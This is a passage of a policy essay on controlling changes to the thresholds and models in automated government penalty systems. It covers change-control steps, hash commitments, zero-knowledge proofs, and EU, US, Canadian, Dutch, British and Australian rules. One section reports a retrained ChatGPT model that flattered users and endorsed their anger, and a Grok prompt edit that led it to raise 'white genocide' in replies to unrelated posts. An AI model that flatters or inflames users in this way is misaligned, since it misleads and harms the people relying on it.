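Moving the work in-house does not solve this either. After using the contractor Concentrix for tax credit checks, HMRC decided to do them with its own staff. It later matched child benefit records against Home Office travel data to find claimants who had been out of the UK for more than 12 weeks, and no contractor earned a commission on these cases. According to the National Audit Office's *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce child benefit fraud*, HMRC had too little governance and risk management and did not consider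 the effect on claimants.

An agency on a fixed budget may also want to keep its caseload up, because it could lose staff the following year if cases fall. A flat-fee vendor that fears losing its contract has the same incentive, as former EviCore employees described. Neither has an *r* written into a contract, so a ban on contingent pay would not change their incentives.

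## Controlling changes to deployed AI systems

No matter how a government pays an operator, the operator can still change the system's settings for other reasons. A second kind of rule therefore governs who may change the settings, what they must find out first, and whom they must tell. These rules now have to cover more than they would have when Chicago began accepting 2.9-second yellow lights, because many newer systems use models that learn from data.

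### Settings in a learned model

Someone has to enter a new number to change a points-based tool like ICE's. A learned model gets its internal values from training on examples, so its decisions can change while every written rule stays the same.

Retraining is the most routine cause of change in a deployed system. When a vendor retrains its model each year on the latest cases, overall accuracy usually improves, but the error rate for a particular group may still rise. The new cases also reflect the operator's practices that year. If reviewers were told to be strict, the retrained model will produce stricter decisions, even after the instruction lapses.

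An operator that rents a model online may also get a new version without asking for one, as Together AI's customers did when the company redirected their requests to a different model. A system that uses a large language model also follows written instructions, called a prompt. Changing "serious doubt" to "reasonable doubt", as the Dutch managers did, would take a one-word edit to the prompt and would apply to every case from then on.

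Many systems also require human review unless the model's confidence reaches a cut-off. Suppose a health insurer automatically approves a treatment request if its model is at least 90% confident that the request meets the guidelines. The old model reaches 90% on 700 of every 1,000 requests, and a more cautious replacement reaches it on 550. With the same cut-off, 150 more requests go to reviewers. If reviewers deny 12% of those, 18 more treatment requests are denied.

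On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released a retrained version of the model behind ChatGPT, which turned out to flatter users and endorse their doubts and anger. The company explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version did well on standard tests, and users in a small trial liked it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway, without an announcement, because it expected the change to be subtle. Two days later it edited the prompt to limit the damage, then restored the previous version, which took about another day.

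The second change came on 14 May, when somebody at xAI edited the prompt for its chatbot Grok. Grok then began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts. xAI said the edit had bypassed its review process, and promised to publish Grok's prompts and prevent staff from changing them without review.

Neither chatbot fines people or refuses them benefits, and nothing suggests that either company made its change to raise revenue. But OpenAI relied on a measure that improved as the answers got worse, a mistake similar to the one British police chiefs made when they judged face searches by how often the searches returned a match.

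### A change-control procedure

Software firms and device makers have long used change control, a fixed procedure for approving changes. A version for systems that penalise people could have seven steps.

The operator first lists every setting in a register and names an owner for each. The register has to include the instructions given to human reviewers, the number of cases staff can handle, and the version of any rented model. Chicago's 2.9-second rule, for example, would not have appeared in a register of camera settings alone.

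The second step is to keep a change log, which should include the old and new values of each changed setting. Each decision should also include the number of the version that produced it, so the operator can later find everyone affected by a bad setting.

Third, the operator forecasts who will be newly flagged. In the benefits example from the beginning, lowering the threshold from 80 to 60 flags another 700 claims, of which 150 contain an overpayment. The agency can count the 700 by running both thresholds on old claims. It cannot learn from its records how many contain an overpayment, because nobody investigated claims that scored below 80, so staff must check a random sample of the 700 by hand. In a sample of 100, they would find about 21 overpayments, which would put the true share between about 13% and 29%. Even the top of that range is far below the public's threshold of 75% in the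 earlier example, so a sample of 100 is enough to reject the change. The forecast should also give the expected revenue and break down the newly flagged people by group.

Fourth, someone who does not gain from the change approves or refuses it. This rules out anyone in Chicago whose budget depended on the fines, and the British police forces that wanted more leads. The approver also needs direct access to the data. Australia's Ombudsman was independent of Robodebt but relied on what officials told him, some of which was false.

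The fifth step is to notify the public and whoever hears appeals. The notice should describe the change and give its date and the number of people it is likely to affect. Chicago's hearing officers were dismissing tickets under a standard that the city had already abandoned, and a notice would have revealed the discrepancy much sooner.

The sixth step is a trial. The operator can first run the new setting silently, recording what it would have done. If Chicago had done this with the 2.9-second rule for one month, it would have found that the rule would produce about 11,000 extra tickets. The operator can then apply the setting to a random half of cases, which separates the effect of the new setting from any change in the caseload. The setting should expire on a fixed date unless the approver renews it.

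The last step is to plan how to reverse the change. The operator keeps the old version and decides beforehand which results would make it switch back. For a rented model, this requires a contract that keeps the old version available, because suppliers retire old versions. The operator also has to reopen the decisions the new version has already made. Robodebt had no plan for reversal, and the Australian government kept using it after its unfairness had become apparent by early 2017. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023) reports about 220,000 reviews under the scheme before 2017 and about 929,000 from early 2017 onwards.

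Restoring an old setting is also a change, however. British police chiefs did this when they dropped the higher match threshold after a month, and a procedure that exempted reversals from review would have missed that important decision. A reversal should be exempt from the forecast only if the approver has agreed to it in advance.

### Proving which model and threshold made a decision

A change log is only useful if the operator cannot rewrite it. A cryptographic commitment prevents this without making the settings public. The operator computes

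*c* = *H*(model, threshold, *r*)

where *H* is a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, and *r* is a long random number. It publishes *c* before using the system. If an auditor later asks for the model and threshold, the operator hands them over with *r*, and the auditor recomputes *c*. Changing the threshold from 60 to 59 would produce a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second set of values that gives the same one. The random number keeps the threshold secret in the meantime. Without it, anyone who had the model could try every threshold from 0 to 100 and see which one matched.

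Hashing also protects the log. Each entry includes the hash of the entry before it, so altering an old entry changes every later hash. If the operator sends the newest hash to an auditor each week, the auditor can detect changes to any entry more than a week old.

Hashing takes little computing time, since an ordinary computer can hash a 10-gigabyte model in under a minute. But the commitment shows only that a certain model and threshold existed on a certain date, not that the operator used them on a particular case. An auditor can check that by rerunning the case on the committed version. A random sample of cases is enough. If 2% of outcomes came from a different setting, a sample of 150 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. The operator must commit to its decision records before the auditor draws the sample. Simple scoring models give the same answer each time, but a language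 model may not, so some mismatches will occur even when the operator used the committed version.

A zero-knowledge proof is a calculation that lets an operator show an outsider that the committed model and threshold produced a given output, without revealing anything else about them. Proofs for small models are already fast. Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Zero Knowledge Proofs for Decision Tree Predictions and Accuracy*, took 250 seconds to prove the results of a decision tree with 1,029 nodes on 5,000 cases, or a twentieth of a second per case. Proofs for large models take much longer. Sun, Li and Zhang (2024), in *zkLLM*, took just under 15 minutes to prove one run of a language model with 13 billion parameters. At that speed, an agency deciding 2,000 claims a week would need about three machines working around the clock. Newer methods probably need less computation, but proving every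 decision by a large language model is still likely to take far more computation than making it.

Such proofs don't show that a setting was fair or that the data were correct. Robodebt would have passed this kind of check, because its software averaged people's income as the department intended.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act has the most detailed rules on changes to AI systems, but those for high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were postponed by amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), the rules for high-risk uses listed in Annex III now start on 2 December 2027. These uses include decisions on public benefits and much of policing. Rules for AI built into regulated products follow on 2 August 2028.

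The Act covers systems that infer from their input how to generate an output, so it would not cover some of the systems in the earlier cases, such as a rule that rejects yellow lights under 3.0 seconds or a formula that divides a year's income by 26. It would cover the Dutch risk model, which staff trained on examples, and face-matching software.

The most important term for high-risk systems is "substantial modification". Under the definition quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 96*, a change qualifies only if the provider (the body that developed the system or put its name on it) did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with those requirements or alter its intended purpose. The European Commission's *Article 43* requires a new assessment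 after such a change, even if only the current user will go on using the system. A deployer (the body using the system) that makes such a change takes on the provider's legal duties.

It is unsettled whether a deployer's new threshold counts. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a Brussels think tank, describes a hypothetical retailer that buys software to rank job applicants. Its staff use the vendor's configuration screen to adjust the scoring weights and lower the cut-off for the shortlist. This may change the risks even though the code and training data stay the same, and the paper calls for official guidance on such cases. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the companies that gave the series support or comments. Firms that update their products often would benefit from a narrow definition, but the uncertainty is real.

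A vendor that supplies a slider from 0 to 100, and had the whole range assessed, has foreseen every setting. If the vendor had only one threshold assessed, a deployer that moves it has no evidence that the system is still accurate enough. CERRE describes the breadth of the first assessment as a strategic choice for providers.

In British tests of live face recognition, which compares passers-by with a list of wanted people, the accuracy figures depended on the software's settings. At the settings used by two police forces, the software had an 89% chance of recognising someone on the list. With 10,000 faces on the list, it had at worst a 1 in 6,000 chance of wrongly flagging a passer-by. According to the government guide *Police use of facial recognition* (2025), the testers noted that the algorithm would become less accurate if police changed their settings. The guide leaves the choice of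 threshold to the police.

The most sensible reading is that moving a threshold within the assessed range is not a substantial modification, but moving it outside that range may be. Treating every threshold change as substantial would have odd results. An agency that investigates its top *k* cases lowers its threshold whenever it hires staff, and could need a new assessment each time. The definition also doesn't distinguish between raising and lowering a threshold, so British police could have needed the same assessment to raise their match threshold, which reduced bias, as to lower it again.

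The European Commission's *Recital 128* explains that when a system keeps learning after deployment, automatic changes to its algorithm do not count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and had them assessed. This exemption does not cover a manager who lowers a threshold by hand, because that change does not come from the system's learning.

A series of minor updates can also add up to a substantial modification. CERRE suggests that regulators could check for this periodically, although it warns about the extra work. It also describes a hospital where one program's risk score sets the alarm threshold of another. When the vendor of the first program recalibrates it under an approved plan, the second may start to miss patients whose condition is getting worse, even though nobody has changed the second program.

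The duties on deployers may be more useful than the definition. Article 26 requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions for use, assign trained people to oversee the system, monitor how it works and keep its logs for at least six months. A provider could state in those instructions which thresholds it has tested. A deployer that went outside them would then be in breach, whether or not the change was substantial. Article 27 requires public bodies to assess the effect on people's rights before first use and to update the assessment when the facts in it change, but it leaves them to judge when that has happened.

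Article 72 requires the provider to monitor a system after launch by collecting data on its performance throughout its life, but the provider may not know what threshold each customer has chosen. CERRE finds no direct requirement for third parties to tell the original provider when they modify a system.

The Commission must publish guidelines on substantial modification and, under the 2026 amendments, on the duties of deployers. European Parliament Research reports that the first harmonised standard for high-risk systems appeared in October 2026 and covers quality management by providers. The Act requires a provider's quality system to include procedures for managing modifications.

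### Rules in North America

Memorandum M-25-21, issued by the White House's Office of Management and Budget in April 2025, sets rules for US federal agencies' use of "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect on people. Agencies must test such a system before using it, write an impact assessment, have someone who did not develop the system review that assessment, and monitor the system afterwards, including for changes to it. An agency's chief AI officer can waive these requirements. The memorandum excludes software that only follows rules written by people, so it probably does not cover ICE's points-based tool. Each agency also approves its own changes, so the rules do little to stop an agency that wants the stricter setting.

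The US Food and Drug Administration has the closest thing to a full change-control system, though only for medical devices. Under a 2022 law, a manufacturer can submit a "predetermined change control plan" with its application to sell a device. According to the agency's guidance, the plan should describe each planned modification, include a protocol for making and testing it, and assess its benefits and risks. Once the agency authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without further authorisation. A change outside the plan needs a new submission if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

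This arrangement requires a forecast and approval before the change is made, and the approver gains nothing from the change. Its weakness is that it can leave some settings to the user. If a manufacturer gets clearance for an adjustable alarm threshold, a hospital can choose any value in the cleared range for any reason.

Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers federal departments that use software to make or assist administrative decisions. Unlike the American memorandum, it includes systems that follow fixed rules, so it would cover something like Robodebt's averaging. A department must publish an algorithmic impact assessment before launch and update it on a schedule and whenever the system's functionality or scope changes. A department could argue that a new threshold changes neither. However, the directive also requires departments to keep every released version of a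 vendor's software, so an auditor could rerun earlier versions.

### Registers and Australia's reforms

The Dutch algorithm register opened in December 2022 as a voluntary public catalogue. Residents can use it to learn that a system exists and roughly what it does. They can see that a setting has changed only if the entry includes the setting's value, somebody updates it, and the earlier entry is available for comparison.

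Britain's equivalent is the mandatory Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, which most fraud-detection tools had not met. The National Audit Office recommended that officials give specific advice on how to publish details of such tools without revealing weaknesses. It also wanted public bodies to report how their analytics affect different groups of customers, but found that few did.

Its advice to keep optimising algorithms for savings works less well as a safeguard. It does call for fewer false positives, but on the grounds that staff have to review them. In the threshold formula, that reasoning counts the department's cost and leaves out most of the harm to the person flagged.

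The EU is also building a database of high-risk systems. Under the amendments published on EUR-Lex, providers must still register a listed system that they judge not to be high-risk, but they need to submit less information than before.

The Australian government accepted all 56 of the Robodebt royal commission's recommendations, some only in principle. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet set out a commitment to create a consistent legal framework for automated decisions. The commission wanted this framework to provide for publishing business rules and algorithms so that independent experts could examine them. The government also promised new legal duties for officials who respond to the Ombudsman. Under another accepted recommendation, if Services Australia, the successor to the Department of Human Services, plans to exempt a group of people from compliance checks, it must document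 the criteria and normally include them in the technical specifications, so removing the exemption later would leave a trace.

From 10 December 2026, Australian privacy law is also due to require organisations, including federal agencies, to describe in their privacy policies the kinds of significant decisions they make by computer, but these descriptions would be too general to reveal a decision threshold.

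The government rejected the commissioner's suggestion to end the exemption that keeps Cabinet documents out of freedom of information requests, saying that ministers need to speak frankly in private. The exemption therefore still protects the papers most likely to show that a savings target caused a change. In Robodebt's case, those papers became public only because of a royal commission.

### Three past changes under these rules

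The table supposes that each set of rules had covered the operator in question, wherever it was.

| Rules | Chicago accepts yellow lights of 2.9 seconds | Dutch officials need only reasonable doubt | British police reverse a higher match threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | No, because a fixed rule is not AI | No, because the model stayed the same | Unsettled, and depends on the range assessed |
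| US federal memorandum | No, for the same reason | No, for the same reason | Perhaps, through monitoring, but without an outside approver |
| US device change plans | Probably, unless the plan allowed it | No, because it was an instruction to staff | Only if the new value was outside the cleared range |
| Canadian directive | Perhaps, if it counted as a change in functionality | Unlikely, because the software did not decide whose payments to stop | Unlikely, because a search for suspects is not an administrative decision |
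| Dutch and British registers | Only if the entry gave the value | Only if the entry described the standard of proof | Only if the entry gave the value |
| Australian commitments | Perhaps, if experts could see the business rules | Unlikely, because it was not an automated rule | Perhaps, if the threshold was published |

Almost none of these laws cover the Dutch change, though it may have done the most harm of the three. The laws apply to software, and the Dutch managers changed what officials had to believe before stopping a family's payments. An operator could therefore avoid the rules by leaving its model alone and rewriting its instructions to staff. The seven-step procedure would catch this only if the register included those instructions.

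### Evasion and delay

Officials object that publishing thresholds helps people evade them, and for some settings they are right. If a benefits agency ignores income differences under $1,000, a claimant who knows that can safely hide $900. Drivers in Říčany who learned that tickets began at 14 km/h over the limit could drive 13 km/h over it without being ticketed.

The objection is much weaker for the three changes in the table. A driver cannot control whether a yellow light lasts 2.95 seconds. A suspect cannot change how closely his face resembles his custody photograph, and one who wears a mask will do so whatever the threshold is. Knowing that officials needed only reasonable doubt might have made a fraudster slightly more careful, but it would have helped honest parents far more, because they would have known what they had to answer.

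Where there is good reason to keep a threshold secret, the operator can announce the date of the change and the number of people it expects to flag, give the threshold to an auditor, and publish a commitment to it. It can reveal the old threshold once it has been replaced. People who receive a penalty still need to know the rule that applied to them, or they cannot contest the penalty. Over time their notices will reveal some thresholds, which the operator has to accept in order to penalise people fairly.

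The harder problem is that requiring approval can delay corrections. If a faulty setting wrongly penalises 20 people a week and approval of the fix takes six weeks, 120 people will be wrongly penalised in that time. Similarly, CERRE argues that companies will put off improving their systems if too many updates count as substantial under the EU rules.

One option is to let operators immediately make changes that flag fewer people, with a review afterwards, but require approval before they make changes that flag more. Under this rule, British police could have raised their match threshold immediately but would have had to justify lowering it. Flagging fewer people can let a dangerous suspect or a real fraud through, so the later review has to count those cases.

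An approver who sees hundreds of tiny changes will stop reading them. The operator could be allowed to make a change without approval if it is forecast to increase the number of people flagged by less than, say, 1%, and no single group bears most of the increase. The 1% must be measured from the last approved setting. Otherwise, an operator could avoid approval by making a series of small changes, just as it could avoid the alerts of Chicago's early warning system.
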